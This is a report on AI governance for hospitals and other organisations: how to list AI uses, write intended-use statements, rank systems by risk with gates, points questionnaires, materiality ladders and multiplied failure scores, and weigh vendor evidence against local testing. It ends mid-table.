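# Ranking AI systems for safety controls, and what vendor certificates can replace

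## What has to be decided, and why staff are short

Hospitals, banks, drug makers and public bodies now use many AI systems, many of which they buy. These systems are software that predicts events, sorts cases or writes text, and whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In this report, the vendor is the company that supplies a system, whether or not it built the underlying model. The organisation is the body that uses the system in its own work and is responsible for the results.

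An organisation with many AI systems and few staff has to decide which systems get testing, monitoring and a reviewer's attention first. It also has to decide which checks to leave out because the vendor's certificates and test reports already cover them. Both decisions affect how the same staff use their time. If they repeat a test that the vendor did properly, they have less time for systems that nobody has tested. But relying on a report that does not apply may leave a fault in place.

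Some hospital managers make both decisions in one scheme. *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a plan in which applications from vendors the organisation knows and trusts get a quick review, while higher-risk tools go through a separate channel for a comprehensive evaluation. Any such scheme is hard to apply to a high-risk tool from a trusted vendor, because a particular use can be risky even when the company is trusted.

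### The terms, in one small hospital

A hypothetical independent rural hospital has 60 beds, about ten AI systems and two IT staff, neither of them a data scientist. One of the systems is an alert that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The *intended use* of a system is the task, people, data, setting and decision for which the organisation uses it, as written down before testing. The alert's intended use might be to warn ward nurses about adult inpatients who may be developing sepsis, based on the vital signs and laboratory results in the record, so that a nurse examines the patient. Using the same software in the emergency department, where many patients have no laboratory results yet, is a new intended use, even if the code is unchanged.

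A *control* is any measure that lowers the risk of a system in use, such as restricting the alert to adult wards or counting the cases it missed each month. *Human review* is a control in which a person checks outputs before or after they take effect, as when a doctor corrects an AI-drafted visit note before signing it. This can take a lot of time. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI (systems that produce new text) in hospital paperwork and found that outputs of good average quality could still contain consequential errors and need a lot of checking. A *tier* is a group of systems that receive the same controls. The hospital might put the sepsis alert in a top tier, with a test on its own patients and monthly monitoring, and put its predictor of missed appointments in a bottom tier that is checked once a year.

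*Vendor assurance evidence* is whatever the vendor supplies to show that its system is sound: certificates, audit reports, regulatory clearances, model documentation, test results. One example would be a table of the alert's accuracy at three university hospitals. *Certification*, one kind of vendor assurance evidence, is an outside body's statement that a product, process or management system meets a named standard. The alert's vendor might hold a genuine certificate for its information security that has no bearing on whether the alert catches sepsis. *Local evidence* is what the organisation gathers on its own data, people and workflow to show that a system fits its intended use. The hospital could run the alert over last year's records and count how many sepsis patients it would have flagged in time.

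### How much testing hospitals report

The fullest figures on local evidence are for American hospitals. In 2023 the American Hospital Association (AHA) began asking about predictive models in the technology supplement to its annual survey, and Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals for the journal *Health Affairs*. The university's summary, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals ran these tests on their own data. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built models themselves.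 Those that predicted risks for inpatients also tested more often than those that used models for billing or for following up outpatients.

A federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), extends the series by a year. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% had checked at least a few for bias, but only 71% and 57% had done so for all or most of their models. In 2023, the shares that had checked all or most of their models were 63% and 44%. These are close to the *Health Affairs* figures, which therefore probably describe hospitals that tested most of their models. If so, thorough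 testing became more common between the two years, while the share of hospitals that tested any models barely changed.

Results vary widely around the averages. The table shows the 2024 results from Chang and colleagues. The three testing columns cover hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to follow the stricter count.

| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
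|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A hospital's size matters less than whether it belongs to a health system. Small hospitals trail large ones by nine percentage points on accuracy checks, while independent hospitals trail system members by 35. A small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts, but an independent one has to find its own.

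Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey to count how many of three practices (accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. About 47% applied all three and 33% applied none. Of the hospitals that applied none, 28% already had generative AI in their record system, so limited testing experience had not kept them from adopting the newer tools.

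Since then the number of systems has grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used 2025 survey data from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI, 77% generative and 69% predictive. The 69% does not show a fall from 71%, because the 2025 questionnaire asked separately about tools outside the record system. The share of hospitals using generative AI inside the record system rose from about 32% to 61% in a year. Hospitals with at least one use reported an average of 9.35 of the 16 uses listed.

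AHA (2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools had been evaluated on local data, and for what share they held information on development and testing. Richwine and colleagues report on adoption, uses and suppliers, but not on those answers. The 2024 figures therefore remain the best guide to local testing, and they cover only predictive models. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a smaller study drawing on just over two dozen health system leaders, suggests that problems continue. It found significant gaps in validation and in testing environments.

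All the national numbers are hospitals' own reports. The AHA asked each chief executive to have the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, fill in the form. Nobody inspected the tests. About 58% of hospitals replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts weight the answers to correct for this, but they can only correct for traits they can observe, and a hospital too stretched to fill in a survey may also be too stretched to test its software.

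The survey's wording probably also overstates how much local testing small hospitals do. The question was about models evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed member of a large system could truthfully answer yes after a test on patients at the system's city hospital, a hundred miles away. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said that nobody had. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed its model would struggle to ask the right company for test results.

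These figures are about American hospitals, and they cannot show whether a small bank or a town council tests more or less.

### Why smaller organisations lean on vendors

Expertise is the obvious shortage. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2026) gathered the obstacles that researchers on rural health AI acknowledged in their own papers. Poor data sources and small data volumes came up most often, followed by a lack of data science expertise at rural facilities. Much of this stems from a lack of money. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) reported on an Oklahoma researcher who argues for investment in hospitals that lack the funds to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might also skip robust evaluation because managers underestimate the harm, see no financial reward for testing,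 or believe that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

Hospitals also often get a predictive model as a feature of record software that they bought years earlier for other reasons. In the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from the developer of their record system. Among independent hospitals the share was 82%, and only 23% had any model of their own, compared with 55% of hospitals in health systems. Even these figures for hospitals' own models may be too high, since Richwine and colleagues suspect that most self-developed AI is a commercial model with local modifications, such as rewritten instructions. They also found that hospitals with AI from their record vendor had about two and a half more uses than comparable hospitals without it. A hospital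 can switch on a feature with little effort and without setting aside time to test it. Generative AI comes from more varied suppliers, and 85% of the hospitals that use it have at least one tool from a third party, so someone has to read evidence from more companies.

The third difficulty is that a small hospital has too few cases, which hiring a statistician would not fix. Suppose the invented hospital sees 40 patients with sepsis in a year and the alert catches 32 of them. The catch rate is 80%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the hospital cannot tell a mediocre alert from an excellent one. A hospital with 400 cases and the same catch rate would get a range of roughly 76% to 84%. Checking for bias is harder still, because it means splitting the 40 patients into groups, some of which may contain only three or four people. A vendor with dozens of customers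 can pool their cases if the customers allow it.

The load on these hospitals is likely to increase. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence on whether such tools improve access to care or patients' health there.

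### Should a vendor's tests stand in for local ones?

One argument for letting them do so is that hospitals would otherwise repeat many of the same tests. Everson and colleagues report that the AHA's census covers 4,376 general hospitals outside the federal government. If 81% of them use AI, with 9.35 uses each, that makes about 33,000 uses, and testing each for one working week would occupy more than 600 people for a year. Just over half of hospitals use Epic's record system, so some 2,300 could each end up checking the same readmission model, most of them with less data and less skill than Epic has. Their results would often be worse than the vendor's, because a test on 40 patients can fail a good system or pass a bad one by chance. Hospitals do not rerun the clinical trial of every medicine they stock. It seems more sensible to test a product once, thoroughly, with outsiders checking the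 work, and to share what users learn afterwards, as some of the proposals collected in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* would do through national oversight bodies. Small hospitals could then use their limited staff time for work no vendor can do for them, such as watching how their own nurses respond to an alert.

The opposing argument is that the vendor has not seen the place where the system will run. A model's accuracy also depends on the patients, the equipment, the record-keeping and the staff who act on the output, all of which vary between sites. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the population in the evaluation and the population in use. Its example is Epic's sepsis model, which did far worse in outside evaluations than in the company's figures. A health professional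 interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) said that "the real-life performance of AI tools is never what is being marketed". The comparison with medicines is also weaker than it looks, because an AI system's output can depend on how promptly staff enter a patient's temperature, while a tablet's effect does not. On this view, a regulator's clearance is not enough either. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) calls for local validation as well wherever patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from those the developer worked with. Small and rural hospitals may differ the most. According to McDill, Nong worries that they buy "off the shelf" products designed for patients who may look very different from their own. The vendor's tests would then be least informative for the hospitals with the least capacity to run others.

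## Listing the systems and writing down what each is used for

A hospital needs to know which AI systems it has before it can decide whether to trust a vendor's tests of them. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes most hospital AI as narrow tools, each attached to one vendor's system or one department, and notes that executives struggle to get a single view of what exists and where it operates. Patients are unlikely to alert the hospital to systems it has missed. They and their families often notice other kinds of harm early, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, points out that clinical AI is often largely invisible to them. Regulators may also want a list of these systems. In 2022, California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to request a list of all the commercial tools they used to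 support clinical decisions, according to Duke-Margolis (2024).

### How full the list should be

*AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for inventories of AI systems that are "resourced according to organizational risk priorities". This means an organisation should spend more time on its list if its systems could do more harm. The companion playbook recommends listing every system, since a partial list may be much less useful, but accepts high-risk systems and those in high-stakes settings as a minimum. NIST is now revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

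The minimum is hard to apply because nobody can tell which systems are high-risk until somebody has listed them. A small hospital can avoid this problem by writing one line for every system and a full entry only for those that affect diagnosis, treatment, access to care or payment. One line takes a few minutes, while a full entry might take an hour or two, mostly spent talking to the people who use the system.

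Regulators and firms don't always agree on how much the list should include. In 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed that financial institutions list purchased AI products, AI features inside other software and even small decision engines, according to Fintech News Singapore. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, replied that oversight should depend on "context, use, and impact" and stay feasible where AI is only part of an ordinary service. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the final guidelines cover all AI technologies but let firms adapt their approach to their risks.

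To decide which products to list, a hospital could borrow a cut-off from American federal agencies. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), from the White House budget office, leaves out common commercial products such as a word processor whose AI only suggests text or corrects spelling. The hospital would still have to check how staff use the product. A spelling checker needs no entry, but a drafting assistant in the same word processor does once a nurse uses it to write to patients.

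### Finding the systems

Purchasing records are the easiest place to start, because the hospital's finance office already keeps them. Someone goes through the software contracts and marks every product that predicts, scores, sorts, transcribes or writes. This misses free tools and any AI features that vendors added after the purchase. Medical devices need a separate check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them in the United States, publishes a list of devices that contain AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of American healthcare organisations, suggests comparing that list with the hospital's own device register.

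Vendors usually describe their additions in release notes, the documents that accompany a software update. Searching the past year's notes for words such as "predict", "score", "suggest", "summary" and "assistant" is faster than reading them all and should find most new features, since vendors have an incentive to advertise them. The record system's notes should be searched first, because most hospitals with predictive AI get models from their record system's vendor.

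A short staff survey can find the tools that never went through purchasing. The American Hospital Association's latest survey form (2026) includes a ready-made checklist of 18 kinds of use, from sepsis prediction to billing codes, with separate boxes for tools from the record system's developer and tools from elsewhere. A department head could complete it in 15 minutes. It also needs a free-text question, because a chatbot that answers staff questions about hospital policy would fit only under "other administrative use cases". IoD Ireland, a body for company directors, offers a 14-question survey for department heads and a sample of employees. It advises managers to present the survey as a listening exercise rather than a compliance review, which matters because a nurse who has pasted patient notes into a free chatbot is unlikely to say so on a form that looks like it could lead to discipline.

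The hospital should also send every existing vendor the same questions, even if the vendor's products seem unrelated to AI. It could ask, "Which features of the products we hold use AI, including features that are switched off? Which of these did an update add or switch on in the past year? Whose model does each one use?" The hospital should then check the answers against the release notes and the survey. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for AI systems sold to American local governments. It lists corporate secrecy and limited access to technical expertise among the barriers to buyers understanding what they have bought.

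The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends watching network traffic for connections to known AI services. This can reveal staff using public chatbots, but it takes skill and should involve the privacy and legal teams. It would also miss many AI features in a vendor-hosted record system, because those connections start from the vendor's servers. For a hospital with two IT staff, network monitoring can probably wait.

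### What an entry must hold

Information belongs in the first version of an entry if its absence would stop someone from ranking the use or from reaching the right person when it fails. By that test, a full entry needs:

- the product, its vendor and, where the vendor will say, the underlying model and its version
- the intended-use statement
- the person responsible for the use
- who reviews the outputs, and when
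- which patient data the system receives and where the data goes
- whether the use is switched off, on trial or routine
- the date the contract comes up for renewal, when the hospital has most bargaining power

Another reason to name a responsible person is that news of a model change needs to reach someone who can act on it. For this purpose, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main American hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), calls for clear channels between vendors and whoever monitors a tool. NIST also recommends naming a person or team to maintain the list itself.

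Other details can wait. A specialist quoted in TechTarget, a trade publication, would also record cost, usage levels and measurable outcomes, which are useful later. NIST's playbook mentions data dictionaries and links to source code, which a hospital that buys its software may never see. AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* lists the risk level as a basic detail, but the hospital can only fill that in after scoring the use. If nobody knows an answer, the entry should say "not known" and give the date someone asked the vendor, because a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

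### Why each entry is a use and not a product

The same language model can draft a staff newsletter and a discharge summary. A mistake in the newsletter is embarrassing, but a wrong dose in the summary can cause serious injury because the patient's next doctor will rely on it. A single rating for the product would therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses, even though the vendor, model and security certificate are the same for both.

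Classifying a whole product at once would also waste time. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises classifying a use at the higher level if any part of its workflow is high-risk. This makes sense for a single use, because a mostly harmless process can contain one dangerous step. But if a hospital applied the rule to a whole product, a newsletter written with it would get the same checks as a discharge summary. OMB avoids this by having federal agencies identify a system's reasonably foreseeable uses before they buy it and judge whether any of them is likely to be high-impact.

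Staff may find hundreds of uses for a general-purpose assistant, which makes the list longer, but most of these uses can share an entry. For example, drafting a newsletter and drafting a job advertisement carry much the same risk if a manager reads both before they go out. A use needs its own entry when it affects different people, informs a different decision or has a different person acting on the output. The Council's guide leaves AI used only for individual staff productivity to an acceptable-use policy.

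Some facts do belong to the product, such as its contract, its security certificate and where it stores data. The hospital can keep these on a second sheet of the same spreadsheet, with one row per product, and link each use to its product's row. Departments then don't have to repeat the vendor assessments and security reviews that *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* lists among the costs of isolated systems.

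### Writing the intended-use statement

NIST asks organisations to document a system's purpose, setting, tasks and scope, and how people will use and oversee its output. A hospital's written statement should therefore include who acts on the output and which uses are excluded, as well as the basic definition of intended use.

A poor statement for a chest X-ray tool would be: "AI software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays faster and more accurately." This could have come from the vendor's brochure. The software might reorder the radiologist's queue, mark suspicious areas on the image or clear normal images without a doctor, and each of these would need a different test. A good statement for the same tool might look like this:

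| Part | Chest X-ray triage |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag images that may show a collapsed lung |
| Inputs | Frontal chest X-rays from the emergency department's fixed machine |
| People affected | Adults X-rayed there, including those whose images move down the queue |
| Decision | Which image the radiologist reads next |
| Who acts on the output | The radiologist on duty, or the remote reading service at night |
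| Excluded uses | Children; portable bedside X-rays; treating an unflagged image as normal; sending a patient home before a radiologist has read the image |

Someone planning a test now knows which images to collect and what to measure, such as how many collapsed lungs the tool misses and how much sooner a radiologist sees the ones it flags. From the line on people affected, they can also see a harm that is easy to overlook, which is that every false alarm makes another patient wait longer.

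The excluded uses matter most when the hospital reads the vendor's evidence. If the hospital's statement includes children but the vendor tested only adults, the hospital has to exclude children or find other evidence for them.

The person who runs the work should write the statement, with the vendor's description of the product at hand. A quick check is to give the statement to a colleague who has never used the tool, along with five or six real cases, and ask which cases the statement covers. If the colleague can't tell, the statement needs more detail.

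### How lists go wrong

Some AI features never reach the list. Fintech News Singapore describes AI arriving in an automatic update that nobody at the institution approved, under a contract that doesn't cover it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's model policy has the hospital list features that could be activated later and keep embedded AI off until a committee has reviewed it. This works only if the vendor provides an off switch and advance notice. OMB tells federal agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features, but a small hospital may struggle to get the same term. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) lists limited negotiating power among the difficulties small health centres face. A hospital that can't get advance notice can search the release notes every quarter, but it will find some features only after staff have started using them.

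A system's uses can also grow after approval, without any change to the software. Suppose a hospital approves a no-show predictor to choose which patients get a reminder call. A busy clinic then starts double-booking the appointments of patients with high scores. A wrong prediction, which used to lead to one unnecessary phone call, may now result in two patients arriving for the same slot. Those who have missed appointments for lack of transport are the most likely to have to wait. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists shifts in how people use a system among the changes that can bring unforeseen risks. Monitoring can catch such a shift only if there is a written statement of the system's permitted and excluded uses to compare it with. If the statement excludes overbooking, the clinic's manager can see that the new practice needs approval.

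The third error is to overlook that several systems use the same supplier's model. A hospital may buy from three vendors whose products all use the same language model. If the model fails, all three products may fail on the same day. The Council's guide warns that the supplier of an outside model can withdraw it without the vendor's agreement, and that a replacement needs to be tested again because it may not perform as well. Good results from all three vendors would also count for less than three independent results, because a weakness in the shared model could affect every product. Sorting the list by underlying model shows which systems share one, provided the vendors have disclosed it.

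### The example hospital

The worked example from here on is another invented hospital, with 90 beds instead of 60. It has 400 staff hours a year for checking AI, about a fifth of one full-time job. The hours in this example are invented too. Six uses on the hospital's list need a full entry. A full check means testing the system on the hospital's own cases, reading the vendor's evidence and looking at how staff use the output.

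| Use | What the system does | Hours for a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Warns ward nurses about adult inpatients who may be developing sepsis | 160 |
| Drafting of visit notes | Turns a recorded consultation into a note for the doctor to correct and sign | 120 |
| Chest X-ray triage | Moves possible collapsed lungs up the radiologist's queue | 100 |
| Billing-code suggestions | Proposes codes for a billing clerk to accept or change | 80 |
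| No-show prediction | Picks patients for a reminder call | 30 |
| Staff policy chatbot | Answers employees' questions about hospital rules | 10 |
| **Total** | | **500** |

The hospital is 100 hours short. Suppose its vendors also say that the systems for visit notes, billing codes and chat all use the same language model. If the supplier replaced that model mid-year, repeating the three full checks would take 210 hours, more than half the annual budget.

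To save at least 100 hours, the hospital could skip the X-ray check, which takes exactly 100, or skip both the billing and no-show checks, which together take 110. It could also cut every check by a fifth, but the sepsis check would then lose 32 hours, more than the whole no-show check takes. To choose among these options, the hospital also needs to consider how much harm each check might prevent.

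## Scoring and ranking the systems

The hospital has to rank its six uses by risk to decide how to divide its 400 hours among them. Four kinds of method can help. A yes/no gate splits the uses into two groups, questionnaires and materiality assessments sort them into levels, and multiplied scores rank them from first to last.

### Yes/no gates

A gate is a yes-or-no question that puts a use in the top tier if the answer is yes, regardless of any other facts about the use. A typical gate is "Does the output affect someone's treatment, credit, employment or liberty?" Reviewers need only the intended-use statement and a list of serious effects, so they can decide in minutes.

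American federal agencies use a gate of this kind. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the head of the federal personnel office, applies it to recruitment. A use is "high impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
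- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

An agency first checks whether the use is on a list that OMB presumes to be high-impact, which includes screening job applicants. It then asks whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. Finally, it looks for other rules that apply either way, such as veterans' preference. An agency can overturn the presumption, but an official has to send the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI laws, says every agency must fill that post.

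The second step is difficult because the same product can fall on either side of the gate, depending on how carefully an official reads. In Kupor's view, software that summarises applications is not a principal basis if an official reads the underlying documents and reaches an independent conclusion. If officials simply ratify its output, the use is high-impact even though a person signs every decision. Kupor wrote the memo to encourage agencies to adopt AI, and it places most common hiring uses outside the gate on the condition that officials read the documents and decide independently.

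Doctors who sign AI-drafted visit notes could claim the same exemption, and the hospital would have to find out whether they correct the notes. For ranking, it is safer to answer the gate question as if nobody reviewed the output. Review is a control, and a hospital that counts it at this stage may rank a use low and then stop paying for the review that justified the low rank. Canada is stricter than the United States on this point. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, its rules cover systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision.

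A gate cannot rank the uses that pass it, and a broad question lets too many through. If the hospital asked only whether an error could affect treatment, the sepsis alert, the X-ray triage and the visit notes would all pass, and their full checks would take 380 of the 400 hours. A narrower question, such as whether an error could kill or permanently injure someone, would leave more of those hours free.

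Several gates in a row can sort systems into more than two groups. *Large language models in healthcare* proposes three tiers: administrative drafting at the bottom, documents for clinicians that a human must sign in the middle, and anything that influences diagnosis or treatment at the top. The visit notes would fall in the middle. The review bases its proposals on regulatory guidance because 89% of the studies it covered tested models on benchmarks or simulations.

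### Questionnaires with points

In a scoring questionnaire, staff answer many small multiple-choice questions. Each answer carries points, and the total falls into a band. Canadian federal departments must complete one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they automate all or part of an administrative decision. Anyone else can reuse it under an open licence. The table shows its structure, based on the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Mitigation means whatever a department does to reduce the risk.

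| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Ease of explaining outputs, learning during use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of decision and line of business | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
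| Data | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | | **41** | **77** |

The data questions carry slightly more points than the questions about effects on people. A system with sensitive inputs and mild consequences could therefore score as high as one with ordinary inputs and serious consequences.

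The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If its mitigation points reach 80% of the maximum, which means at least 62 of the 77, it takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise it takes nothing off. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

- Level I, little to no impact: up to 25%
- Level II, moderate: 26% to 50%
- Level III, high: 51% to 75%
- Level IV, very high: 76% and above

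Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, or 56%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. With 61 points, the system stays at Level III, so a single answer about audit trails could change its level. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and it doesn't change the level of a system in the upper part of a band.

The level determines what the department must do. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review projects at Levels II, III and IV. One claims-processing system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had a raw risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I with no peer review. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had maximum scores of 126 for risk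 and 46 for mitigation. If those maximums applied, the system scored 24% for risk and 63% for mitigation, its mitigation score was too low to earn a deduction, and three more risk points would have made peer review compulsory.

Departments complete the assessment when design begins and again before launch, and they publish the second result. They must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. If a department adds safeguards later, the level stays the same until it completes a new assessment.

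The questionnaire requires departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. In an organisation that buys its software, this would make a vendor that refused to describe its data look safer than one that admitted a weakness. A hospital that borrows the questionnaire should instead give "not known" the highest score until the vendor replies.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also objected to yes/no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which called for a subjective judgement and left no room to explain it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that an update in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Even so, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer.

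Das and colleagues studied the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and the immigration department rated it Level II, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. They compared this rating with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Some described waits of many months, and one pregnant woman was trying again, after a refusal, to bring her parents over for the birth. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and their posts cannot show that the sorting system caused any of the delays. But a questionnaire about decisions can miss the harm they describe, because a person may suffer from waiting even when the final decision is correct.

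*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for psychotherapy that uses AI and virtual reality, has a shorter questionnaire. It gives zero to three points for each of seven factors: clinical risk, data sensitivity, number of users, project phase, the AI's autonomy, gaps in staff skills, and resources. A total of 14 or more leads to the strictest oversight, and a total of 7 or less leads to the lightest. Including resources makes sense for judging how much help a clinic needs, but it is less useful for ranking systems inside one hospital, because the same staff shortage would raise every score by about the same amount.

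### Materiality and inherent risk

Banks have ranked models for longer than most hospitals have used AI. On 17 April 2026, three American regulators issued revised guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It separates how much depends on a model from how likely the model is to be wrong. A bank would work through it like this:

1. Describe the model's *purpose*. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.
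2. Estimate its *exposure*, which is how much the output matters to business decisions. The bank can measure this, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.
3. Combine purpose and exposure into *materiality*. A high reading on either is enough to call for more rigorous oversight.
4. Assess *inherent risk*, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
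5. Judge the overall risk by reading inherent risk in the context of materiality.

Suppose a bank uses a complex model to choose which customers receive a leaflet, and a simple scorecard to approve $2 billion of mortgages. The leaflet model has the higher inherent risk, but very little depends on it. The bank can treat it as immaterial, which means keeping it on the list, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material, such as the bank starting to use the marketing team's scores to set credit limits. The scorecard would get the thorough review, even though it is easier to understand.

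The scheme has no points, cut-offs or formula, so each bank has to define its own levels and write down its reasons. This makes the scheme quick to adapt. A hospital could measure exposure by the number of patients affected, and judge purpose by whether the output affects treatment, payment or office work. It would also have to replace the regulators' definition of model risk, which covers only adverse financial consequences, with one that includes harm to patients.

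The regulators also recommend assessing risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods. The example hospital would assess its three language-model uses together, because separate scores would not show how they are connected.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They exclude generative AI and agents, and leave each bank to decide how to govern those systems. A bank that bought the same three language-model products as the hospital would therefore have to rank them under its own rules.

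The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (July 2026) comes closer to what a small organisation needs. It applies to financial firms of every size on the island, but its "materiality ladder" fits on about a page and covers generative AI and agents. A firm compares each use of AI with descriptions of three levels for each of eight factors. The table leaves out regulatory reporting, financial crime, data sensitivity and complexity.

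| | Low impact | Medium impact | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | None, or indirect | Indirect but real, or direct with meaningful human review | Direct and significant, or hard to put right |
| Autonomy | None | Supports a decision | High, with little human intervention in real time |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct or stop | Possible with some effort | Difficult to unwind quickly |
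| Reliance on a vendor | Limited | Material | Critical |
| Possible response | Name an owner, do basic checks, test before use | Approve formally, test in a structured way, define human oversight | Get senior approval and independent validation, keep a fallback |

The Commission describes the ladder as an aid and not a checklist, and it gives no rule for a use that is low on one factor and high on another. A firm could place such a use at the highest level any relevant factor reaches, which is cautious and easy to apply consistently. A use's level on the ladder also depends on human review, whereas the American scheme assesses the model's inherent risk. A Jersey firm could therefore place a lending tool at medium because an employee checks each case, but would need to move it up if those checks became a formality.

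### Multiplied scores

Failure mode and effects analysis comes from engineering. A team lists the ways a process could go wrong, called failure modes, and rates each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three ratings, and the failure with the highest product gets attention first. Many teams use scales from 1 to 10, but a scale from 1 to 5 is easier to describe in words. The hospital might define its ratings like this:

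| Rating | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor annoyance | Less than once a year | Obvious at once |
| 2 | Inconvenience or small cost | About once a year | Staff usually notice in time |
| 3 | Temporary harm or substantial cost | A few times a year | Staff notice about half the time, or late |
| 4 | Serious harm | About once a month | Staff usually miss it |
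| 5 | Death or permanent injury | Once a week or more | Staff almost always miss it |

The team ranks whole uses by scoring the most worrying failure of each. A nurse, an IT employee and the person responsible for the use could do this together, starting from the intended-use statement. They would score each failure under current working practices, because the detection rating depends on who looks at the output.

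| Use | Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
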